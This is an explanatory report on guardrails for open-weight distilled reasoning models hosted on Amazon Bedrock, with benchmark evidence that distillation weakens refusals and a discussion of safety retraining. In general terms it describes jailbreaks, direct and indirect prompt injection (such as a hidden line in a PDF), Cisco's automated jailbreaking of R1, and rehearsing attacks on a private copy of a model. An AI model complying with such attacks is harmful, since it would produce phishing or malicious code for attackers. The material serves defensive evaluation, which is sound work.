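# Filters for open-weight distilled reasoning models on managed hosting: prompt attacks, content moderation and topic restriction

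## What are open-weight distilled reasoning models, and how does managed hosting run them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers used to turn a prompt into a response. Familiar examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter open-weight model that customers can run on their own machines (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*). API-only models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, are available only through servers that their developers control or license.

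A developer that controls the servers can surround its model with filters, which are checks outside the model that inspect prompts and responses and can block, mask or flag them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at DeepSeek rated the inherent safety of their R1 model as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and rated it higher when the model was combined with a "risk control system". The downloadable weights do not include that system. A company that builds an application on them becomes the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the model to its own users, and has to arrange any filtering itself.

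Operators that do not want to run their own hardware can use managed hosting, a cloud service that runs a model for them and handles the machines and serving software. Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one example.

### Reasoning traces and distillation

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Before its final answer, R1 writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, between an opening and a closing marker. One of DeepSeek's training examples asks for the only positive integer that makes a certain minimum sum a whole number. The trace starts with geometry, switches to calculus, rechecks a formula that looks too simple, and arrives at 12. The answer after the closing marker gives a derivation without the detours.

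R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes it expensive to run. Distillation produces a model that is cheaper to run by training a smaller model, the student, to imitate the written reasoning and answers of a larger one, the teacher. DeepSeek released six students of R1 along with the model itself, two built from Llama models and four from Qwen2.5 models. According to AWS's *Deploy DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama models in Amazon Bedrock*, the Llama student with 8 billion parameters started from Llama-3.1-8B, a plain pretrained model, and the one with 70 billion started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The Qwen students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters started from the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and those with 14 and 32 billion started from the general versions.

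DeepSeek trained all six on about 800,000 samples it had first assembled to train R1. For the reasoning samples, Guo and colleagues had an intermediate version of R1 answer each prompt several times and kept only the correct answers. They checked correctness with fixed rules where possible, and used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, to compare some answers with a reference solution. They also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left roughly 600,000 samples. Another 200,000 or so, covering tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, came largely from V3's training data.

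The exact total is 804,745 samples. Mathematics accounts for 395,285 and code for 211,129, together three quarters of the set. Another 177,812 are in a general category, and the remaining 20,519 are in science and logic. None of the five categories is a safety category, which matters for whether the student models still refuse the requests they should. The samples are long, averaging 5,355 tokens (word fragments).

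DeepSeek used only supervised training for the students, teaching them to reproduce the samples. It did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is trained towards those that score higher. R1 itself went through two rounds of reinforcement learning. The second included a harmlessness score for both the trace and the answer, produced by a separate model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The students did not go through this round, and the samples could not pass on its effects because DeepSeek had assembled them before it began.

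Distillation transfers reasoning ability well. AWS, summarising DeepSeek's benchmarks, puts the 70-billion-parameter distilled model at 80 to 90% of R1's reasoning performance, depending on the task, and the 8-billion-parameter one at 59 to 92%.

### Importing a model

Importing a model means uploading its weights to a managed host so that applications can call it there. Bedrock's import feature is Custom Model Import.

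The operator first downloads the model's files from Hugging Face, a public repository. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student needs about 17 GB of disk space, and the 70-billion-parameter one needs about 135 GB. The files include the weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture (the layout of the network), and a few tokenizer files that determine how text becomes tokens.

The weights must be in Safetensors format, which contains no executable code. Files in some older formats can run code on the machine that loads them. AWS accepts only Safetensors partly for this reason, and also scans model containers for vulnerabilities, as it explains in *Protect your DeepSeek model deployments with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. These checks help protect the host's computers, but they don't test how the model responds to dangerous requests.

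The operator then uploads the files to a folder in S3, Amazon's storage service, in the region where the model will run. To register the model, the operator names it in the Bedrock console, enters the folder's path and grants Bedrock permission to read the folder. Bedrock detects the architecture from the files. The job takes 5 to 20 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter student. The model then has an identifier that the application includes in every call.

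Calls to the model go through the host's API, usually an operation named InvokeModel. Chat models are trained on text in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so a prompt without them doesn't resemble that training text. According to AWS's *Invoke your imported model*, Bedrock adds no default markers to an imported model's prompts. They have to come from a template in the tokenizer files or from the operator's own code.

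Bedrock doesn't charge for importing a model, but it does charge for running copies and storage. In AWS's example, an imported 8-billion-parameter Llama model costs $0.157 a minute while active, or a little over $9 an hour, plus $3.90 a month for storage. Bedrock shuts down the last copy after five minutes without a call, and the next user may wait tens of seconds for the model to reload.

### Which models Bedrock accepts

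Bedrock can import a model only if its architecture is on a fixed list. The families below come from AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, and the dates come from *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. That history runs to 24 August 2026 and lists no new import family after GPT-OSS, OpenAI's pair of open-weight reasoning models.

| Family | Versions accepted for import | Notes |
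|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2, 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and the image-reading Mllama | Covers both Llama students of R1 |
| Qwen | 2, 2.5, their image-reading versions, and 3 | Qwen2 and 2.5 since May 2025; Qwen3, text only, since September 2025 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B and 120B | Since November 2025, in one US region |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Models with either architecture | |
| Flan-T5 and GPTBigCode | Models with either architecture | Older designs |

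A text model's weights must also total less than 200 GB. The 70-billion-parameter student fits, but R1 would exceed the limit even at four bits per parameter, and its architecture is not on the list anyway. AWS does offer R1 in Bedrock's managed catalogue, where AWS has already loaded the weights and the customer only picks a model.

*AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), a compatibility guide on an AWS staff site, checked the newest open-weight flagships (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4) in August 2026 and found that Bedrock cannot import any of them either. The obstacle is their architecture, not their size. Earlier generations of all five families are in the managed catalogue. For example, AWS added DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 in February 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026).

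So import has become mainly a route for smaller students and models that companies have customised. AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, still lists the two Llama students of R1 as its DeepSeek options. The list also allows for newer distilled models, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has a Qwen3 architecture, and the small Qwen3 models, which Alibaba trained partly by distillation from larger ones. Zhu (2026), in *Custom Model Import*, documents importing the smallest of these, Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights fit in a single 1.5 GB file. Operators can also import reasoning models that are not students of R1, such as GPT-OSS and QwQ 32B, which AWS named in *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports Qwen models* (2025).

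### One request through a guardrail

A guardrail is a set of filters that the host runs on a model's inputs and outputs. Bedrock's guardrails work with imported models as well as those in its catalogue. The operator has to create a guardrail and attach it to the calls, whereas some other hosts turn on certain filters by default.

Suppose a bank runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama student as a customer assistant. The bank's guardrail has separate filters for harmful content and prompt attacks. It also has one denied topic, which is a subject the operator describes in plain language for a filter to block. In this case, the topic is advice on which investments to buy. A customer asks how to dispute a card payment, and the bank's application sends the question to InvokeModel with the guardrail's identifier.

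Bedrock first checks the prompt, running all the configured filters in parallel to save time, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes. If a filter had blocked the question, the customer would have seen a message the bank wrote in advance, and the bank would have paid for the check but not the model. A question about a card payment passes, so the model generates a response.

Bedrock then checks the response. If the response recommends a fund, the guardrail replaces it with the blocked message, and the bank still pays for both checks and for generating the original response. If the bank had added a filter for sensitive information and the response contained an account number, the guardrail could mask the number and deliver the rest. A response that passes every filter reaches the application unchanged.

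The filters run on machine-learning models, which AWS updates from time to time without any action by the customer. AWS advises operators to keep testing their guardrails. A catch rate measured before an update may not describe the current filter. Operators can also call the filters separately, through the ApplyGuardrail operation, and use them on a model that runs elsewhere.

### Attacks and how to score a filter

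A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse, for example by asking for bomb-making instructions in the form of a scene from a novel. Prompt injection is text meant to override the operator's instructions, such as a customer's message telling a bank's assistant that its rules no longer apply. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document or a tool result, for instance as a hidden line in a PDF that the assistant has to summarise.

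Three numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of bad items it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that produce the forbidden behaviour, and it depends on the model as well as the filter.

Say the bank tests its assistant with 100 jailbreaks and 900 ordinary questions. The filter stops 80 of the jailbreaks, so recall is 80%. It also blocks 18 of the ordinary questions, a false positive rate of 2%. Of the 20 jailbreaks that get past the filter, the model refuses 15 and complies with 5, which makes the attack success rate 5%.

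Suppose the model would have complied with 30 of the 100 attacks without a filter. Of the 80 attacks the filter blocked, the model would have refused 55 anyway, so the filter prevented 25 successful attacks. Recall alone therefore overstates what a filter adds, and it does so more when the model is better at refusing attacks itself.

A low false positive rate can also mislead, because attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of a test set. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the same filter, with its 2% false positive rate, would stop 8 of them and reject about 200 legitimate customer questions.

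### What AWS recommends

AWS strongly recommended guardrails when it brought R1 to Bedrock in early 2025, and still does so on its DeepSeek product page. In its 2025 post on protecting DeepSeek deployments, AWS describes four kinds of filter as critical for distilled open-weight models that customers import: prompt attack filters, content moderation, topic restrictions and sensitive information filters.

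The checklist is sensible, and the AWS post explains how to switch on all four filters. But the post does not rank them or report any measurements, such as recall, false positive rates, or attack success rates with and without the guardrail. It also does not distinguish between deployments, although a bank's public chatbot and an internal coding tool face quite different attacks. An operator who can run only some of the filters because of their cost and latency, or who has to decide how strictly to set each one, needs that evidence from another source.

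## Does distillation weaken a model's own refusals?

Distillation usually weakens a model's own refusals. In English tests, refusals weaken greatly in small students and less in the 70-billion-parameter one, while results in Chinese are mixed. This affects which filters to choose, because a filter prevents harm only where the model would have complied.

### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

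Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They ran the same tests on Llama 3.3-70B and on the student DeepSeek trained from it, so distillation is the main difference between the two models. They also tested R1, DeepSeek-V3, QwQ and two API-only models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Four of the tests consist of harmful requests. AirBench has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, and its developers took the categories from government regulations and company policies. The other three tests come from CyberSecEval, a cybersecurity test suite. The MITRE test contains requests for help with 377 known attack techniques, and the code interpreter test contains requests to write or run malicious code. In the spear phishing test, the model has to trick another model, which plays the victim, over several turns of conversation.

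GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe. The researchers compared its judgments with 240 labels of their own and found 96.7% agreement. The scores below are for final answers, which were safer than the reasoning traces.

| Test | Prompts | Measure | Llama 3.3-70B | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 5,694 | Safe responses | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| MITRE | 377 | Safe responses | 27.1% | 22.3% |
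| Code interpreter | 500 | Safe responses | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Spear phishing | 200 | Conversations with no attack | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 810 | Attack success rate | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | Attack success rate | 25.1% | 39.0% |
| XSTest | 250 | Harmless prompts answered in full | 96.8% | 94.8% |

The student did worse on all four sets of harmful requests, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The MITRE gap is 18 prompts, which could be due to chance. On phishing, Llama 3.3 already attacked the victim in 96% of conversations, which left little room for the student to do worse. The evidence from the code interpreter requests is much stronger. Compliance rose from 41% to 77% for social engineering and from 24% to 68% for post-exploitation (what an intruder does once inside a system). It barely changed for requests to escape a container, which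 isolates running code.

On AirBench, the student was less safe in 13 of 16 broad categories. The share of safe responses fell from 71% to 36% for security risks and from 36% to 14% for operational misuse. But it rose from 62% to 73% for hate and toxicity, from 24% to 31% for sexual content, and slightly for discrimination and bias.

Jailbreaks also succeeded less often against the student. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that distillation compromised safety "consistently in all the safety tests". They did find cases in which reasoning models identified a danger in their traces and then gave a fairly safe answer. But an attack success rate of 75% is still very high, and the improvement would not justify leaving out a filter.

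By contrast, the student was more vulnerable than Llama 3.3 to direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. These succeeded 33.7% of the time against the student and 15.8% against Llama 3.3. Indirect injections, which are hidden in documents or web pages, succeeded 58.2% of the time against both models, so distillation made no measurable difference to them.

The student lost refusals without becoming more useful on harmless prompts. XSTest includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the student fully answered five fewer of them than Llama 3.3 did.

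### The smaller students

Most operators who import a student will want a smaller one. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared five smaller students with instruction-tuned models of the same size, using 1,033 prompts from four English benchmarks. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged the responses.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark with two tasks. In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions about which content is risky. In the second, it receives risky questions, and the researchers count how often it refuses and how often it responds harmfully.

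Each cell below gives the instruction-tuned model first and the distilled one second, in percent.

| Student | English: safe responses (Wang and colleagues) | Chinese: risky content identified (Zhang and colleagues) | Chinese: risky questions refused | Chinese: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 → 35.8 | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7 → 45.4 | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
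| Llama 8B | 85.0 → 55.7 | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 86.5 → 64.5 | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 88.0 → 68.4 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | Not tested | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

The English gaps shrink as the models grow, from 46 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20 at 32 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the one in the bank example, trails its instruction-tuned counterpart by 29 points. On JBB, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, the student gave safe responses to 42%, compared with 96% for the counterpart.

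All five students also did worse than their counterparts on the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak. The 8-billion-parameter student gave safe responses to 53.2% of them, against 73.2% for its counterpart. The 70-billion-parameter model's better jailbreak result therefore doesn't hold for the smaller models. Size may explain the difference, but the two teams used different prompts and judges, so this comparison can't show whether it does.

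Distillation changed the Chinese results much less. Averaged over the six students, accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 76.2% to 74.0%, and the refusal rate fell from 60.7% to 59.4%. Harmful responses also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%, although the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students gave a few after distillation and none before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama 8B student gained accuracy because DeepSeek's samples contained a lot of Chinese, which Llama had seen little of.

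In Chinese, the weak spot was discrimination, which all six students got worse at recognising. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student dropped from 61.5% to 36.1%. Yet in the English AirBench test, the 70-billion-parameter student was slightly better than Llama 3.3 on discrimination and clearly better on hate. A strong score in one category on a single benchmark is therefore not enough for an operator to safely relax the content filter for that category.

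Both teams compared the students with instruction-tuned siblings, but at least one student, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, started from a plain pretrained model. It had no refusal training for distillation to erase, so the comparison isn't a true "before and after". The gap is still real for an operator choosing between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the distilled version, but the 70-billion-parameter pair is better evidence of what distillation itself does.

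### Tests of R1 itself

Some of the best-known warnings about DeepSeek's models come from tests of the full R1, not of its students.

Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm against R1 (*Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*, 2025), using 50 prompts drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The algorithm found a jailbreak for each of the 50, at a total cost of under $50.

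Fifty prompts are enough for that narrow finding. If the attack's true success rate on HarmBench were below about 94%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be less than 5%. But the test measured how R1 responds to an attacker who keeps searching, so it doesn't estimate how often R1 complies with a plain harmful request. HarmBench requests also differ in how dangerous they are. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak score on the benchmark partly to copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song.

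The test provides even less evidence about distillation. Cisco suggests that reinforcement learning, self-evaluation and distillation may have compromised R1's safety, but it tested no distilled student model and no earlier version of R1. A commenter on the post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o don't do much better than R1 on Cisco's own chart. Cisco sells guardrails, and the post recommends buying them from a third party.

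V3, R1's non-reasoning relative, allows a better comparison. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services and ran them in Chinese and English. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in the four categories they could score. Each cell lists V3 first, then R1.

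| Category | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial misconduct | 11.2 → 69.0 | 12.4 → 28.0 |
| Rights infringement | 9.4 → 66.1 | 6.1 → 19.7 |
| Violations of core socialist values | 9.9 → 59.5 | 4.5 → 14.8 |
| Discriminatory content | 21.1 → 54.3 | 14.1 → 27.3 |

R1 was less safe than V3 in every row of the table, by an average of 13 points in Chinese and 49 in English. A bank that tested R1 only in Chinese would underestimate how much unsafe content its English-speaking customers could obtain. With jailbreaks added, V3 was the less safe model. Many of its attack success rates reached 95 to 100%, while R1's were typically 80 to 95%.

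Ying and colleagues attribute R1's higher rates on plain requests to its visible reasoning, but their test can't isolate that cause because R1 and V3 also differ in their training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a smaller gap. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 Chinese and English questions, R1 gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time and V3 17.6%, both without DeepSeek's external risk control system. Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer than V3 on AirBench, at 51.6% against 38.8%. These mixed results make it hard to say in general that reasoning training made DeepSeek's large model less safe, and harder still to infer anything about the models distilled from it.

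### Why refusals weaken

Fine-tuning can erode safety training even when the new data are harmless, and Zhou and colleagues favour this explanation for the 70-billion-parameter student's weaker refusals. Meta taught Llama 3.3 to refuse by adjusting its weights. DeepSeek then adjusted those weights again to make R1's text more likely, using an objective that did not penalise the loss of refusals.

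*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across model families, distilling student models on benign tasks made them better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, meaning the fixed text and markers around each training prompt, played an important part in weakening refusals. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so the effect could be larger or smaller when training updates all the model's weights.

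A second explanation is that the students saw few refusals to imitate. DeepSeek's samples are mostly mathematics and code, and none are categorized as safety data. The general samples may contain some refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't count them in its breakdown. This explanation fits the 8-billion-parameter Llama student better than the first, because that student had no earlier refusal training to lose. It still responded safely to 59% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, so it must have learned some caution from its pretraining or from the samples.

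Adding refusals to the data does not always help, though. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training students on safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher only 3.1% of the time, yet the students became less safe than they were before training. One of the paper's proposed explanations is that the students magnified small flaws in the teacher. A student that sees only the teacher's refusals also can't copy the policy or reasoning that produced them.

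Greater ability can make each failure worse, but it does not explain why a model refuses less, although it is sometimes offered as a third cause. Zhou and colleagues used two reward models, which predict how helpful a response is, to score responses to the AirBench prompts that both Llama 3.3 and its student had answered unsafely. The student scored higher on both, with 0.847 compared with 0.807 on one and 0.086 compared with −0.005 on the other. It also scored higher on phishing skill, at 1.96 out of 5 compared with 1.61.

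Reward models can give higher scores to detailed, well-organised text, so part of the difference may be due to presentation. Still, two models with the same attack success rate may do different amounts of harm, and a filter that stops an attack on the more capable model prevents more harm.

### Newer distilled models

Research from 2026 mostly finds the same pattern. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned baselines. On HADES, a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the distilled ones, a drop of 60 points, compared with the 7 points Zhou and colleagues measured on AirBench.

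Kini and colleagues grouped models by whether they were trained through distillation from a stronger teacher, supervised training on reasoning traces, or reinforcement learning. Toxicity rose most in the supervised group, from 17.7% to 41.9% under neutral instructions, so distillation was not the worst method on every measure. However, the first two groups are not clearly distinct, because DeepSeek's form of distillation is itself supervised training on traces.

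Students can remain less safe than their teachers even when a developer includes safety in the distillation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found this gap across a range of teachers and students using deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. A more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The paper traces some of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the student's base model. Generating several responses and rejecting those that resembled the base model's behaviour improved safety on three benchmarks, although an operator would pay for the extra responses.

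Newer models on Bedrock's import list differ in how they were trained. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from a much larger Qwen3 model and skipped the reinforcement learning stages that the teacher went through, much as DeepSeek did with its students. OpenAI gave GPT-OSS-20B explicit safety training through deliberative alignment, including a reinforcement learning stage with a safety-aware judge. An operator therefore has reason to expect better refusals from GPT-OSS, but still needs to test them. The simplest useful test is to send the same harmful prompts, in the languages customers use, to the candidate model and to an instruction-tuned model of similar size, and compare their refusals.

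### Safety retraining before import

Because the weights are open, an operator can also try to restore the model's refusals by retraining it before uploading it. Retraining leaves the architecture unchanged, so Bedrock can still import the model.

STAR-1, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built for this purpose, has only 1,000 examples. They started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category. R1 then received each instruction with the relevant policy and produced a reasoning trace and an answer. One instruction asks for a deceptive email that steals banking details. R1's trace identifies the privacy rule that the request breaks, and its answer is a refusal.

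GPT-4o scored every example for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. The researchers kept the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three, then cut the set to 1,000 while preserving a mix of sources and categories. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on those examples takes 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards.

| Student | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Reasoning score before | Reasoning score after |
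|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety rises by an average of 40.0 percentage points, while reasoning falls by an average of 1.1 points. All five retrained students also beat the instruction-tuned models they had trailed. These gains took very little data, which suggests the students could already refuse and mainly lacked suitable examples.

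The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced a safety set of 40,000 examples with reasoning traces. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the two smallest students, STAR-1 produced a safety rate 20.9 points higher than the full SafeChain set. The traces also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained on STAR-1's answers alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter student reached a safety rate of only 54.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter student still reached 89.5%.

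The main drawback of this retraining is that models refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, two students retrained on STAR-1 avoided unnecessary refusals only 68.9% of the time on average. Adding up to 915 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. XSTest's questions are deliberately borderline, so ordinary banking queries should trigger far fewer refusals, though a medical or security assistant would receive such questions more often.

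A bank would also face a legal obstacle to training its assistant on STAR-1, because Wang and colleagues released it for non-commercial research. The bank could instead follow the published recipe with its own data, or look for a model that someone else has retrained.

China Unicom has openly released one such set. Zhang and colleagues retrained R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples, mixing safety instructions with reasoning samples to preserve the models' reasoning ability. Across the six students, accuracy at identifying risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, the refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful responses fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Reasoning changed little. The largest drops were 3.1 points on a mathematics benchmark and 4.1 points on a coding benchmark.

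The paper's text reports that refusals rose by 18.39 points for all seven models, but its table shows a rise of 8.39 points, from 60.54% to 68.93%. The safety tests were entirely in Chinese, so an operator with English-speaking users would need to retest the retrained models in English.

The source of the training data can matter as much as its content. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has each model generate its own safety examples, using an added instruction that steers it towards refusal. Training a DeepSeek student on Qwen3-8B's data instead of its own improved its safety by 25.3%, but training one model on the other's data consistently reduced reasoning performance. Self-generated data largely avoided that loss in the paper's tests.

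A filter is still useful even when the student has been retrained well. After STAR-1 training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student responded unsafely to 7% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 13% of the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

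## Who can enforce safeguards on open weights, and who on an API-only model?

The developer of an API-only model, or a cloud company licensed to offer it, can check every request to the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. With an open-weight model, the host and the operator can do this only for the copy they run, and nobody can do it for the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Six controls compared

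| Control | API-only model | Open-weight model on a managed host | Private copy of the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering every request | Developer or licensed host | Operator, plus any default the host sets | Nobody |
| Watching accounts over time | Developer or licensed host | Host for its customers, operator for its own users | Nobody |
| Banning users | Developer or licensed host | Host for its customers, operator for its own users | Nobody |
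| Patching the model | Developer | Operator, or host for catalogue models | Nobody |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer or licensed host | Operator or host, for that deployment only | Nobody |
| Preventing retraining | Developer or licensed host | Nobody | Nobody |

People who run a private copy could apply most of these controls to themselves, but nobody can force them to. An operator that builds on an API-only model can add its own filters and ban its own users, on top of whatever the developer does.

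*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control over the deployment they require. Refusal training and removing dangerous documents from the training data require none, so both protections are still in the weights after a download. Filters and access rules work only where someone controls the server, so a developer can't filter what people do with open weights on their own machines. The bank's customers in the earlier example, however, reach the Llama student only through the bank's application, where a guardrail can check everything they send.

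Monitoring an account over weeks has a better chance of catching a person who asks for a harmful procedure in small, innocent-looking parts, which a filter that judges one exchange at a time can miss. Microsoft does this for the models it sells directly on Foundry, its AI platform, including OpenAI's. Algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse and may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. An AI model reviews the sample by default, and authorised employees review it where necessary. Microsoft can then slow down or suspend the account. Customers can apply for an exemption from human review and the data storage it requires, but automated review may continue.

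The host can identify its own customers but not their users. If one person keeps probing a bank's assistant, the host sees that traffic under the bank's account. The bank needs its own records for each customer to find that person. Without them, it risks having its account suspended, which would cut off everyone who uses the assistant.

The model's developer may not see any prompts or outputs. Microsoft doesn't share them from its serverless deployments with the model's provider. AWS promised the same when it added R1 to Bedrock, as Campus Technology reported in *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails*. This helps protect the bank's privacy, but it also means DeepSeek could not spot or ban an abusive user there.

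When the developer of an API-only model fixes a weakness, every user gets the fix. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) points out that developers can't patch open-weight checkpoints after release. DeepSeek can publish a better version, but the bank has to notice it, test it and import it. The quickest repair on a managed host is therefore usually to change the filter, where the bank can add a rule without changing the weights.

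The developer of an API-only model can withdraw it from everyone, whereas a host of an open-weight model can only stop serving its own copy. Fireworks AI, an independent company that runs open-weight models for customers, offers some of them through Foundry. According to Microsoft, pay-per-token customers get 15 days' notice before one of these models is retired. They can still download the weights and run them elsewhere, which customers of a retired API-only model can't do.

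**Retraining.** Customers can fine-tune some API-only models, but only on servers that the developer or host controls. Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on fine-tuned versions of the models it sells directly and records whether each is fit to deploy. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it without passing such an evaluation. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that people with access to the weights can easily remove or bypass a model's safeguards. A careful operator can also use that access to strengthen refusals before importing the model.

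Control over an API-only model has gaps too. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes millions of requests since late 2024, sent partly through proxies and resellers to get round bans and regional limits. The agencies say DeepSeek used the outputs to train R1 and V3. If they are right, the American developers kept their weights private but lost some control over their models' capabilities, and bans failed to stop determined customers with many accounts.

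### What a hosted filter protects

If the guardrail on the bank's assistant blocks a request for a phishing email, the person who asked can download the same 8-billion-parameter student model and ask again without the filter. The guardrail controls only what the bank's own deployment produces.

Other harms depend on the bank's own deployment. A private copy of the model has no access to customers' accounts, so an attacker who wants the assistant to leak account details has to go through the bank. Bad investment advice also depends on the deployment, because it does damage when a customer believes it came from the bank. A filter can do much more about these harms, since a private copy couldn't cause them.

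A filter does less to limit general misuse when attackers can easily run the model themselves. The 8-billion-parameter student fits on one high-end graphics card. R1 is far larger and needs a server with several, so blocking someone on a hosted copy of R1 hinders them more. They could still rent the hardware or find a host with weaker filters.

API-only enforcement has a similar weakness if an open-weight model can do the same job. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives an example from cybersecurity. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.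 Restricting Mythos Preview delayed attackers, but they then had an open-weight alternative that nobody could withdraw.

The committees also describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account if the tool called its own service. If the tool ran on a private copy of the model, neither DeepSeek nor any host could have intervened, and the banks had only their ordinary security to rely on.

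### Practising on a private copy

Open weights also help people who want to attack a particular deployment. Anyone who learns which student model the bank uses can run a private copy and try as many prompts as they like. There is no account to suspend, and the bank has no record of the attempts. A prompt that works on the private copy has a good chance of working on the bank's copy too, if it gets past the guardrail.

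The guardrail isn't part of the download, so an attacker can't read the bank's settings or its list of denied topics and has to work them out by sending prompts to the live assistant. Each blocked attempt gives the attacker a little information, but it also gives the bank a chance to notice. This is one reason to put a filter around even a model that refuses well, since an attacker can practice getting past the model's refusals in private on a downloaded copy.

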